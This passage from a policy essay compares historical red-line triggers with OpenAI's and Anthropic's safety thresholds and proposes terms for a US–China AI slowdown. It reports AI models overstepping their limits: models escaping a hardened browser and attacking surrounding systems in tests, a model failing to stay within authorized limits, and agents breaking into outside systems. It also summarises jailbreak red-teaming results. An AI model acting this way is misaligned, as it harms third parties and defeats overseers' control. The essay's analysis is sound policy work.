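Russia and China rejected this, arguing that the Europeans' notification was invalid because they had broken their own commitments under the deal and hadn't properly used its dispute procedure. On 18 October Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired on schedule. By then the European Union had restored its own sanctions. Some countries therefore treat the UN sanctions as binding, but Russia and China, which are among the countries best placed to undermine them, do not.

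The Europeans followed the text, but it is less clear whether acting was wise. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and inspectors needed Iran's cooperation to find out what had happened to the uranium. Iran later abandoned an inspection arrangement it had made in September. Waiting another six months might have preserved that arrangement, or it might have given Iran more time and led to the same result.

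China helped create this default and then denied that it had taken effect. A default can keep a veto from blocking an outcome, but it can't make a powerful state accept that outcome. If the United States and China agreed that an AI restriction would return automatically after a breach, either could still say that the other had no right to invoke that provision.

### How the cases compare

| What the state did with the trigger | Case | In hindsight |
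|---|---|---|
| Acted on it as written | Escalator clause, 1938 | No real departure, and the suspicion was correct |
| Acted on it as written | Iran snapback, 2025 | No departure, but Russia and China reject the result and its benefits are unclear |
| Acted for another reason | British dreadnoughts, 1909 | Building was probably wise, but Germany gained nothing by giving assurances |
| Acted on it in part | China's nuclear test, 1993 | Holding back was probably wise |
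| Acted on it in part | Syria, 2012–2013 | The deal was probably better than the planned strikes, but Syria kept some weapons |
| Explained it away | Pressler Amendment, 1985–1989 | Defensible if Afghanistan mattered most, but the certificates misled Congress |

Some of these labels are debatable. Clinton's supporters could say that in October 1993 he did exactly what he had promised, since he ordered preparations at once. The Pressler Amendment belongs in the first row if one looks only at 1990. Someone who thinks a red line implies an attack would put Syria in the last row.

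A clear condition didn't guarantee a full response. Clinton did half of what he had said he would do after a Chinese test that nobody could dispute, while Britain built all four ships on poor evidence of German acceleration. The leaders' existing goals seem to explain their responses better than the clarity of the condition does. McKenna's Admiralty wanted eight dreadnoughts, and the Europeans had been looking for a way to put pressure on Iran. Reagan wanted to keep helping Pakistan, Clinton wanted a test ban, and Obama didn't want another war in the Middle East.

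This is a bad sign for a trigger that requires the United States to offer a slowdown. If the president wants to race, the Pressler case is the closest comparison, and the president may well decide that the AI system hasn't quite met the trigger's condition. A trigger for accelerating would probably face much less resistance, even on weaker evidence.

But of the four decisions not to follow a trigger, three look at least probably wise, and the fourth has serious defenders. This somewhat supports free judgement, or at least letting a leader override a trigger openly. The support is limited because nobody knows what would have happened if the governments had followed their triggers. For example, Clinton's restraint in 1994 would look like a mistake if an American test could somehow have persuaded China to stop testing early.

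### The crossings that never happened

We can't infer from six cases how often governments honour their triggers. These cases are well known largely because people argued about them, and a trigger that a government quietly obeyed is less likely to have become well known. The United States set or helped to set five of the six, so we can learn little from them about how China treats its own commitments. All six triggers were also public, and a government that ignored a secret one might have left no record that historians can read.

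The larger problem is that a trigger meant to deter succeeds when nothing happens. Suppose twenty governments consider crossing a rival's red line, and the threat stops fifteen of them. Historians will study the other five. If the rival punishes only two of those, it will seem to have backed down most of the time, although its threat deterred three-quarters of the governments. The five that crossed may also have had the best reasons to think the threat was empty. Empty threats would then be more common among the visible cases than among threats in general.

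The missing cases weren't necessarily successes, because most states that haven't crossed a given red line never wanted to. A government can easily credit its own warning anyway. In Syria, for example, Assad's forces didn't carry out a large chemical attack in the first year after Obama's warning, but nobody outside Assad's government could say whether the warning was the reason.

The cases also only partly resemble the choice in AI. Two let governments build bigger fleets, one let a government prepare to test weapons, and the other three concerned aid, air strikes or sanctions against a weaker country. None required a state to slow its own work on a technology in which it was ahead.

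## What did AI developers do when their own triggers came into reach?

OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards when their models came near a dangerous capability level, often before they were sure a model had reached it. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development before any model had tested it, and reworded two of its thresholds as its models approached them. The safeguards were manageable for the companies, while a pause might have lasted indefinitely.

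A company safety framework is a set of if-then commitments of the kind Karnofsky described. The company tests its models for dangerous capability levels, and a model that reaches one needs the safeguards listed for that level. If those safeguards aren't ready, the framework may require the company to delay the release or stop training.

The company itself decides whether a model has reached the level. Under the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a group of outside trustees. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. Reagan could interpret the Pressler Amendment generously but couldn't rewrite it, whereas Anthropic's leaders can also rewrite their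 policy if the board agrees.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* repeated that the company would not train or deploy models without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels".

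Anthropic grouped the required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. It says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but it is plausible, because a filter that sometimes blocks paying customers is hard to justify on commercial grounds alone.

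Anthropic had loosened its rules a little beforehand. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. On 14 May, about a week before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The change log in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for both changes, including that few employees could steal a model and that theft mattered less for this risk than a trick that unlocked the model for thousands of users. The reasons are decent, but both changes made compliance easier just as it began to matter.

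In 2024 Anthropic missed its three-month deadline for a round of tests by three days, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic 2026). The next version of the policy allowed six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse.

The February 2026 version went much further. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix still promises to delay development, but the promise depends on what competitors are doing. For instance, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay a dangerous model as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

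One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite suggests a problem for the slowdown offer in the opening case. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Larger studies took so long that better models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Anthropic could add its own safeguards based on this evidence, but it couldn't convince anyone else. A president with similar results might find it just as hard to convince China.

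The other two reasons were that governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but said this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. Rewriting the promise in public was at least more honest than keeping the wording and interpreting it to allow compliance, as Reagan did with "possess".

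Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, gave another reason for the change. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, he said the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, without making anyone much safer. He was defending the change, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, but his insider account describes much the same pressure that the Pressler Amendment put on American officials.

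Critics mostly saw the change as a broken promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. It also reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that some observers now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf as saying the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

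Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepted the logic of the change but thought Anthropic should have written "will not" instead of "cannot". He seems right about pausing, since a company can stop its own training runs. "Cannot" is fairer for the security measures, if RAND is correct that no company could build them alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, told Transformer that a company would have no credibility on the risks of frontier models if it had stopped training them.

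Anthropic changed this commitment while the trigger's condition was still some distance off, which is when a change is easiest to defend. No model had met the condition, so strictly speaking the company didn't explain the trigger away. Since April, its policy has also made explicit that the company may pause in situations the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic therefore moved from a precommitted pause to discretionary reassessment in most situations.

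### Two thresholds that moved

Anthropic's threshold for AI that can do AI research has changed several times. On 10 February 2026, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher, and the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that its judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which served much the same purpose as the analysis it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

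Two weeks later, the new policy set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that "progress" meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, the threshold would require an 81-fold improvement in one year.

In July it added that the pace must be double both what it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must point to further acceleration. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, at no more than five times the cost, would also cross the line.)

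Suppose a chip shortage would have halved Anthropic's pace of progress, but AI tools kept it at last year's level. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but this doesn't cross the July threshold. Anthropic argues that such steady progress needn't lead to the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. This is reasonable, but the company settled the question only as the case became realistic, and its choice made the threshold harder to cross. The wording could matter quite soon, since METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was just below a doubling.

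The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-2, changed on 26 May 2026.

| | February wording | May wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much the model helps | Significantly | Enough to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to use |
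| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

On 9 June, two weeks after the change, Anthropic published its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company judged that the models had not crossed CB-2 and also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

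That finding sounds very close to the February wording, but it wouldn't have been enough to meet it, because the February version also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The May version requires less damage but much more help from the model. Anthropic called the change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a third-party record of such documents. It looks like more than that, since a model could meet the February wording by giving many teams significant help with a terrible weapon, without replacing a top specialist.

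The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the line to avoid crossing it. Crossing it would have committed the company to fairly little, mainly extending its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and sending policy recommendations to governments. But it might have been embarrassing, because the policy recommends much stronger security for the whole industry at this level, and Anthropic had promised to discuss any gap between that recommendation and its own practice.

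Even a duty to publish left room for argument. Anthropic's policy required it to explain how a new model changed its risk analysis if it deployed one that was much more capable. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do this for an earlier Mythos model. The critic thought that Anthropic could defend its handling of one deadline with a slightly generous reading of the policy, and that the lapse mattered mainly as a sign that the company couldn't follow a checklist.

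### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two main levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI prepared for High cyber capability before it was sure any model had it. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High, again as a precaution.

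Six months later, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the morning after, on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

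OpenAI interpreted its own threshold strictly, although a narrower reading would have let it release Astra with fewer restrictions. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert-led tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. Astra also scored 100 percent on one benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. A newer test used 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's browser that runs JavaScript.

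This may be because the response was bearable. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, and at first gave only a small group of testers its most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity. These restrictions were a real commercial sacrifice, but a much smaller one than withholding the model. A Critical label may even have helped sell Astra to companies that want strong defensive tools.

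It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise. The April 2025 version of the framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. While the level was only a possibility, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. By the time it declared the level reached four days later, it considered its safeguards good enough. This is fairly close to what it promised, if one accepts OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards.

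OpenAI's published evidence for that judgement was encouraging but incomplete. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other layers of protection to block the requests that Astra didn't refuse. In a simulated version of the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

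The threshold also wasn't the only reason for the pause. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the incident and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI might have paused after the break-in even if it had never defined a Critical level.

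### Stopping without a new threshold

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported reason was that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, not that it had reached a new level of capability.

A written rule may still have required the same decision. OpenAI had said on 1 September that any model with Astra's cyber abilities needed safeguards against unauthorized actions as well as malicious users. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable and its safeguards couldn't make up for its behaviour, the framework would have required a delay. But this requirement is a standing condition for release, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model meets it. The case therefore shows that a company can hold back a valuable product, but it provides little evidence about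 whether triggers work.

Anthropic also paused some of its AI training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compared this pause with OpenAI's. As with the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic acted after its agents had got into other people's systems.

Incidents seem to have done more than thresholds to stop training at both companies. This makes sense because a break-in shows that an agent can attack a stranger's computer, without much of the uncertainty that made Anthropic's biology tests so unpersuasive. The drawback of relying on incidents is that someone has to be attacked before developers respond. Both break-ins were also mild enough to learn from, but an accident with a biological weapon might not be.

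### If a rival doesn't comply

Anthropic's policy has always made some allowance for reckless rivals, but the allowance has grown. The 2023 version mentioned loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the 2024 version, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, covered the much more ordinary case of another developer passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

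Since February 2026, the promise to delay has depended on rivals. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until its lead is gone |
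| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| None of these | No commitment to delay |

The last row, which the policy doesn't state, is probably the most common situation, because a company will often have a rival close behind it whose safety it can't judge. In 2024 Anthropic was bound unless a rival misbehaved, so its default when the evidence was unclear was to comply. Now it is bound to delay only if it has good evidence about all its rivals, so unclear evidence means that it continues by default.

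The number of rivals also matters. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being close to a highly capable model, the chance that none is close is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. With one rival, it would be 80 percent. The United States might therefore find it easier than Anthropic does to meet a condition that no rival is close, if China is its only serious competitor. But a government can hide a programme better than a company that sells its models to the public.

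OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

All these clauses rest on the argument that a company adds little danger by doing what a rival has already done. Suppose one unsafe model creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a second raises it to 11 percent. The second developer can truthfully say it added only one percentage point. But a developer that expects its rival to go ahead anyway can use the same argument to go first. Anthropic warned that if careful companies paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An escape clause can have a similar result, because each company that uses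 it moves closer to the weakest standard.

### What carries over to states

The pressure from rivals that companies face applies almost fully to states, and is probably stronger between them. A company that falls behind may lose customers and staff, but a government may fear for its security, which gives it even more reason to decide that the other side isn't complying. Karnofsky's original escape clause had this weakness, and the United States and China could each read Anthropic's new conditions as leaving them free to race.

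The burden of the response also matters in both settings. ASL-3 and the restrictions on Astra let the companies keep selling their models, and both companies adopted them while still uncertain. A mutual slowdown is much more like the pause that Anthropic withdrew. If governments behave like these companies, we should expect opposition to a slowdown trigger to begin a year or two before any AI system reaches it, when officials first work out what it would require.

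A government might find such a trigger harder to change if it were set in statute, because a president would need Congress to amend it, whereas Anthropic needed its board's approval. A presidential directive would offer less protection than Anthropic's policy does, since the next president could cancel it alone and, if it was classified, nobody outside the government could compare the old and new wording.

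The companies also had an easier task than states would. They had full access to their own models and could test them for as long as they chose, but they still couldn't say whether some models had reached a trigger. A government would sometimes have to judge a rival's secret system. And the companies' commitments were only partly meant to influence their competitors. No rival had agreed to stop training if Anthropic did, so Anthropic could abandon its promise without ending anyone else's restraint. If the United States or China abandoned a similar promise, the other's slowdown could end within days.

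This evidence comes from two American companies over about two years, and much of it is self-reported. Neither company had to choose between honoring a binding pause and keeping its place at the frontier. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy partly because it seemed likely to face that choice.

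## How can a trigger be made harder to explain away?

Leaders explain a trigger away when denying the facts is easier than admitting them and refusing to act. Good drafting can make open refusal the easier choice. It can ensure that Congress, voters and the rival know when a president has refused to slow down, though it can't stop a determined president from refusing.

### Who measures and who decides

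A trigger is easier to explain away when the person who judges whether it has been met also has a reason to avoid the response. Reagan judged whether Pakistan had a bomb while wanting to keep sending it aid, and Anthropic's chief executive helps decide whether a model has crossed a threshold while also having to sell the model. The obvious remedy is to have one body test the system and report the result, and someone else choose the response. If the testers also had a say in the response, they might report that the system fell just short of the threshold because they thought a slowdown would be a mistake.

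The United States already has a split of this kind, though nobody designed it for the purpose. Asia Society calls it the expertise-authority gap, because the agencies that know the most about testing AI have little power compared with agencies that know less. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most expertise, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it test their models voluntarily, and it can't block a release. The National Nuclear Security Administration has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. The National Security Agency has far more influence in Washington, but it also carries out cyberattacks, so it has its own uses for a dangerous model.

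A June 2026 executive order began to connect the two sides. The security agencies, working with CAISI, set a benchmark for cyber capabilities that determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. But the benchmark is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials applied it honestly. The order also lacks a duty to respond, which is the part a trigger needs most. If CAISI reports a crossing, a named official should have to act or refuse in writing.

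The testers also need enough money and staff to defend an unwelcome result. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, put CAISI's budget at $10–20 million and recommended $59.2 million a year. Britain's equivalent was due to get $88 million. The best-paid job in the relevant US testing budget offered $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. The report also recommended that a standing group of agencies write playbooks listing the government's legal powers for each kind of AI risk. It found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had no mechanism for changing policy quickly when a model crosses a critical threshold.

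China would have to choose a tester first. Its Cyberspace Administration clears generative AI services before the public can use them, and other ministries cover industry, policing and intelligence. But Asia Society found no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutes, represents China's safety researchers but doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do. The foreign ministry may well handle the talks, but it can't give orders to the security or planning agencies. Chinese test results should probably go to the party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration, because Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, sits on it.

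### What happens if nobody acts

A report that the threshold has been crossed should start the response unless somebody decides to stop it. The United States has used this method to close military bases. Most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases, but none wanted to lose the one in their own district. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list, the president accepted or rejected it as a whole, and the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against them within 45 days, which it never did.

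The method worked partly because most members wanted the overall result, and there may be no such agreement about slowing down AI. But it shows how a default changes what opponents have to do. A member who wanted to save a base had to assemble a majority, whereas delay had previously been enough.

A default also needs legal powers behind it, and Egan and colleagues describe some that work quickly. In 2024, for example, the government's cybersecurity agency told federal departments to disconnect a vulnerable product within two days. But such directives apply only to civilian federal agencies and their contractors, not to an AI company's own data centre. Major parts of the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents wide powers over industry, had lapsed when they wrote. Stopping a private training run by default would probably take a new law.

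The Constitution limits how automatic that law could be. A 1985 law required automatic spending cuts and assigned an official whom Congress could remove to determine them. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law the next year because someone who answers to Congress can't exercise executive power. So an American trigger could rely on independent testers for the facts, but it would probably need an executive official to order the response, even if the law left that official no choice.

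The weak point of any default response is the report that triggers it, because a president who can't change a test's result may delay the test instead. Drafters can set a deadline for each report and treat a missed deadline as if the threshold had been crossed, at least to trigger a mild first step.

### Letting a leader say no

The Pressler Amendment had no waiver at first, but Congress later let presidents waive the sanctions on Pakistan. George W. Bush did so in September 2001, citing national security, without having to pretend anything about Pakistan's weapons. An AI trigger should allow a similar waiver, in which the president signs a written finding that acknowledges the test result and explains why the country will go ahead anyway.

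The finding should be public, or at least shared with Congress and the rival. Disclosure provides the penalty in the priced-override model and gives the next president a record to answer for.

A legislative vote is a stronger check, but an override should lapse after, say, 60 days unless Congress approves it, rather than stand until Congress votes it down. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress can normally stop a president only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to overturn the veto. With automatic expiry, a president with a good reason might lose the override because Congress was deadlocked, so the law should guarantee a quick vote.

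A time limit on an override does little if the president can renew it without anyone else's approval. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

### How strong the first step should be

OpenAI and Anthropic accepted new safeguards while they were still unsure about a threshold, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A government will probably behave similarly, so the first step should be one that a reluctant leader would accept, which might be securing the model against theft and telling the other government about it. A temporary limit on larger training runs could follow if a second test confirms the result, and a longer slowdown could wait for a negotiated agreement.

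Smaller steps help only if they reduce the danger, which purely symbolic steps don't do. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a leader would lose 40 by switching posture and 30 by ignoring a real danger. This leader ignores the danger. But if the leader would lose only 10 by taking a smaller first step, that step is worth taking as long as it removes more than a third of the danger.

The drawback is that a leader may take the first step and stop there, as Clinton did after China's nuclear test. Each later step therefore needs its own date and its own default. But if everyone knows that a mild measure leads automatically to a severe one, leaders will again be tempted to deny that the trigger was met. It seems best to make the early steps automatic and require a decision for the most severe one.

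### When the trigger should fire

The response takes time, so the trigger has to fire before AI reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a government wants restraint in place by the time AI has a 160-hour time horizon, which is about a month of full-time human work. Horizons double every four months, and the response takes six months. They will double one and a half times while the government responds, so the threshold should be

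T = 160 / 2^(6/4) = 160 / 2^1.5 ≈ 57 hours

In general, the trigger horizon is T = H / 2^(L/d), where H is the horizon at which the response must be ready, L is how long the response takes, and d is the doubling time. The government may be wrong about d.

| Actual doubling time | Correct threshold | Time from 57 to 160 hours | Horizon when the response is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 hours | 4.5 months | 226 hours |
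| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 5.4 months | 180 hours |
| 4 months | 57 hours | 6 months | 160 hours |
| 7 months | 88 hours | 10.5 months | 102 hours |

With a 57-hour trigger, the response is ready six weeks late if horizons double every three months, and four and a half months early if they double every seven months.

How long the government takes to respond can matter even more. Egan and colleagues note that a federal regulation typically takes two to three years from proposal to implementation. If the response takes two years, the trigger would have had to fire at 2.5 hours, roughly the level they report for GPT-5 in 2025. If the government had the law, orders and inspectors ready and could act within a month, the threshold could be about 135 hours. This is a strong argument for preparing early, because a sceptical president can reasonably say at 2.5 hours that nothing alarming has happened,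 and a trigger closer to the danger is harder to explain away.

If officials test only every three months, a crossing could go unnoticed for that long, which raises the total delay to nine months and lowers the threshold to 34 hours.

A fixed number can also become outdated before anyone signs it. If Astra could do about a work week's worth of human work in September 2026, as The Information reported, four-month doublings would have taken the frontier from 40 hours to 57 by November. Drafters could instead write the formula into the trigger, using the doubling time that testers measured over the previous year. The threshold would then adjust without a new political decision, though officials could still argue about the measurement.

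### How the restraint ends

A leader will find restraint easier to accept if it comes with a stated condition for ending it. But a leader can explain away that condition too, by claiming that the danger has passed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies how an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI could relax its cap or end.

He began with eight entries on earlier treaties: the START treaty on nuclear arsenals, the Washington Naval Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None gives specific criteria that would end the whole treaty. They deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its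 purpose.

Several arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so the clause restrains a leader very little. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and many members still don't recognize that withdrawal. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons adds a useful limit by keeping a state that is in an armed conflict bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could similarly stop a state from leaving while testers are examining one of its systems.

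Finke grades seven types of condition by four criteria. Accuracy is whether the condition shows that the parties have dealt with the risk, even when companies or opponents try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition holds and trust the evidence. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps, and precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before.

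| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
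| Leave it to a later specification | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

(His text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, although his table says medium.)

No condition is both highly accurate and highly verifiable. An experiment Finke describes suggests why. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the first test would have been easy to verify but inaccurate. Incident counts can be manipulated, since someone who wants to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

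Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic benefits from it. If so, they will care a lot about getting the condition right. If they are less worried, or some leaders are looking for a way out, verifiability should probably come first, because a vague condition gives those leaders more room to argue.

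Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, and the parties have to accept them. If the parties can't agree on conditions by the end of the term, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state can withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

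Leaving the conditions until later is sensible, because nobody can write good ones today. But the limits seem to end unless the parties agree to continue them, so a government that wants to race only has to reject every proposal for five years. Having the limits continue unless the parties agree to end them would remove that option, though it might also stop the government from signing.

### Setting, changing and leaving the limits

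Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much stricter draft for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ could start only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country's inspectors could block it by doing nothing.

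A technical body would test the permitted models and propose new limits, which either the United States or China could veto. In an emergency, the head of the body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. This is a good way to act quickly on uncertain evidence, but a government that disliked a stricter limit could end it after 30 days by withholding approval.

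| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A cap on training compute, without a fixed figure | 10²⁴ operations, with approval needed above 10²² |
| How it changes | The parties agree on conditions that a new organization proposes | A technical body proposes, and the United States or China can veto |
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two more | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
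| Notice of withdrawal | Four months | Twelve months |
| What a leaver gives up | Nothing specified | Its large clusters of AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

The draft treaty makes leaving very unattractive. Other members could still sabotage or even attack a former member's AI projects if it tried to build superintelligence. This might restrain a small country, but neither the United States nor China is likely to hand over its chips when it leaves, and attacking either could start a major war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build and mention alternatives, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

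The MIRI draft also lets the United States and China each veto inspections of their own territory, because inspecting a suspicious site takes the consent of the whole executive council, and they are its first members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule on paper, since an inspection that one member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it within 12 hours. However, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Under the MIRI draft, the two countries' intelligence agencies would also be watching each other, and governments may rely on them anyway.

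### A sample clause

The clause below applies to the capability in the opening case. It combines a short automatic pause with an offer to negotiate.

1. Each government appoints five testers to a joint panel for fixed terms. Every three months, the panel runs three tests of whether the most capable models in each country can carry out AI research without human direction. It publishes the results within 14 days.
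2. A model crosses the threshold if at least five testers find that it passed two of the three tests. It also crosses if its developer already uses it for such research, or if a government keeps it from the panel.
3. Seven days after the panel reports a crossing, each government secures its most capable models and stops any training run larger than the largest its country has completed. The pause lasts 60 days. The governments meet within its first 14 days to negotiate a longer slowdown.
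4. The panel repeats the tests within 30 days. If fewer than five testers still find a crossing, the pause ends.
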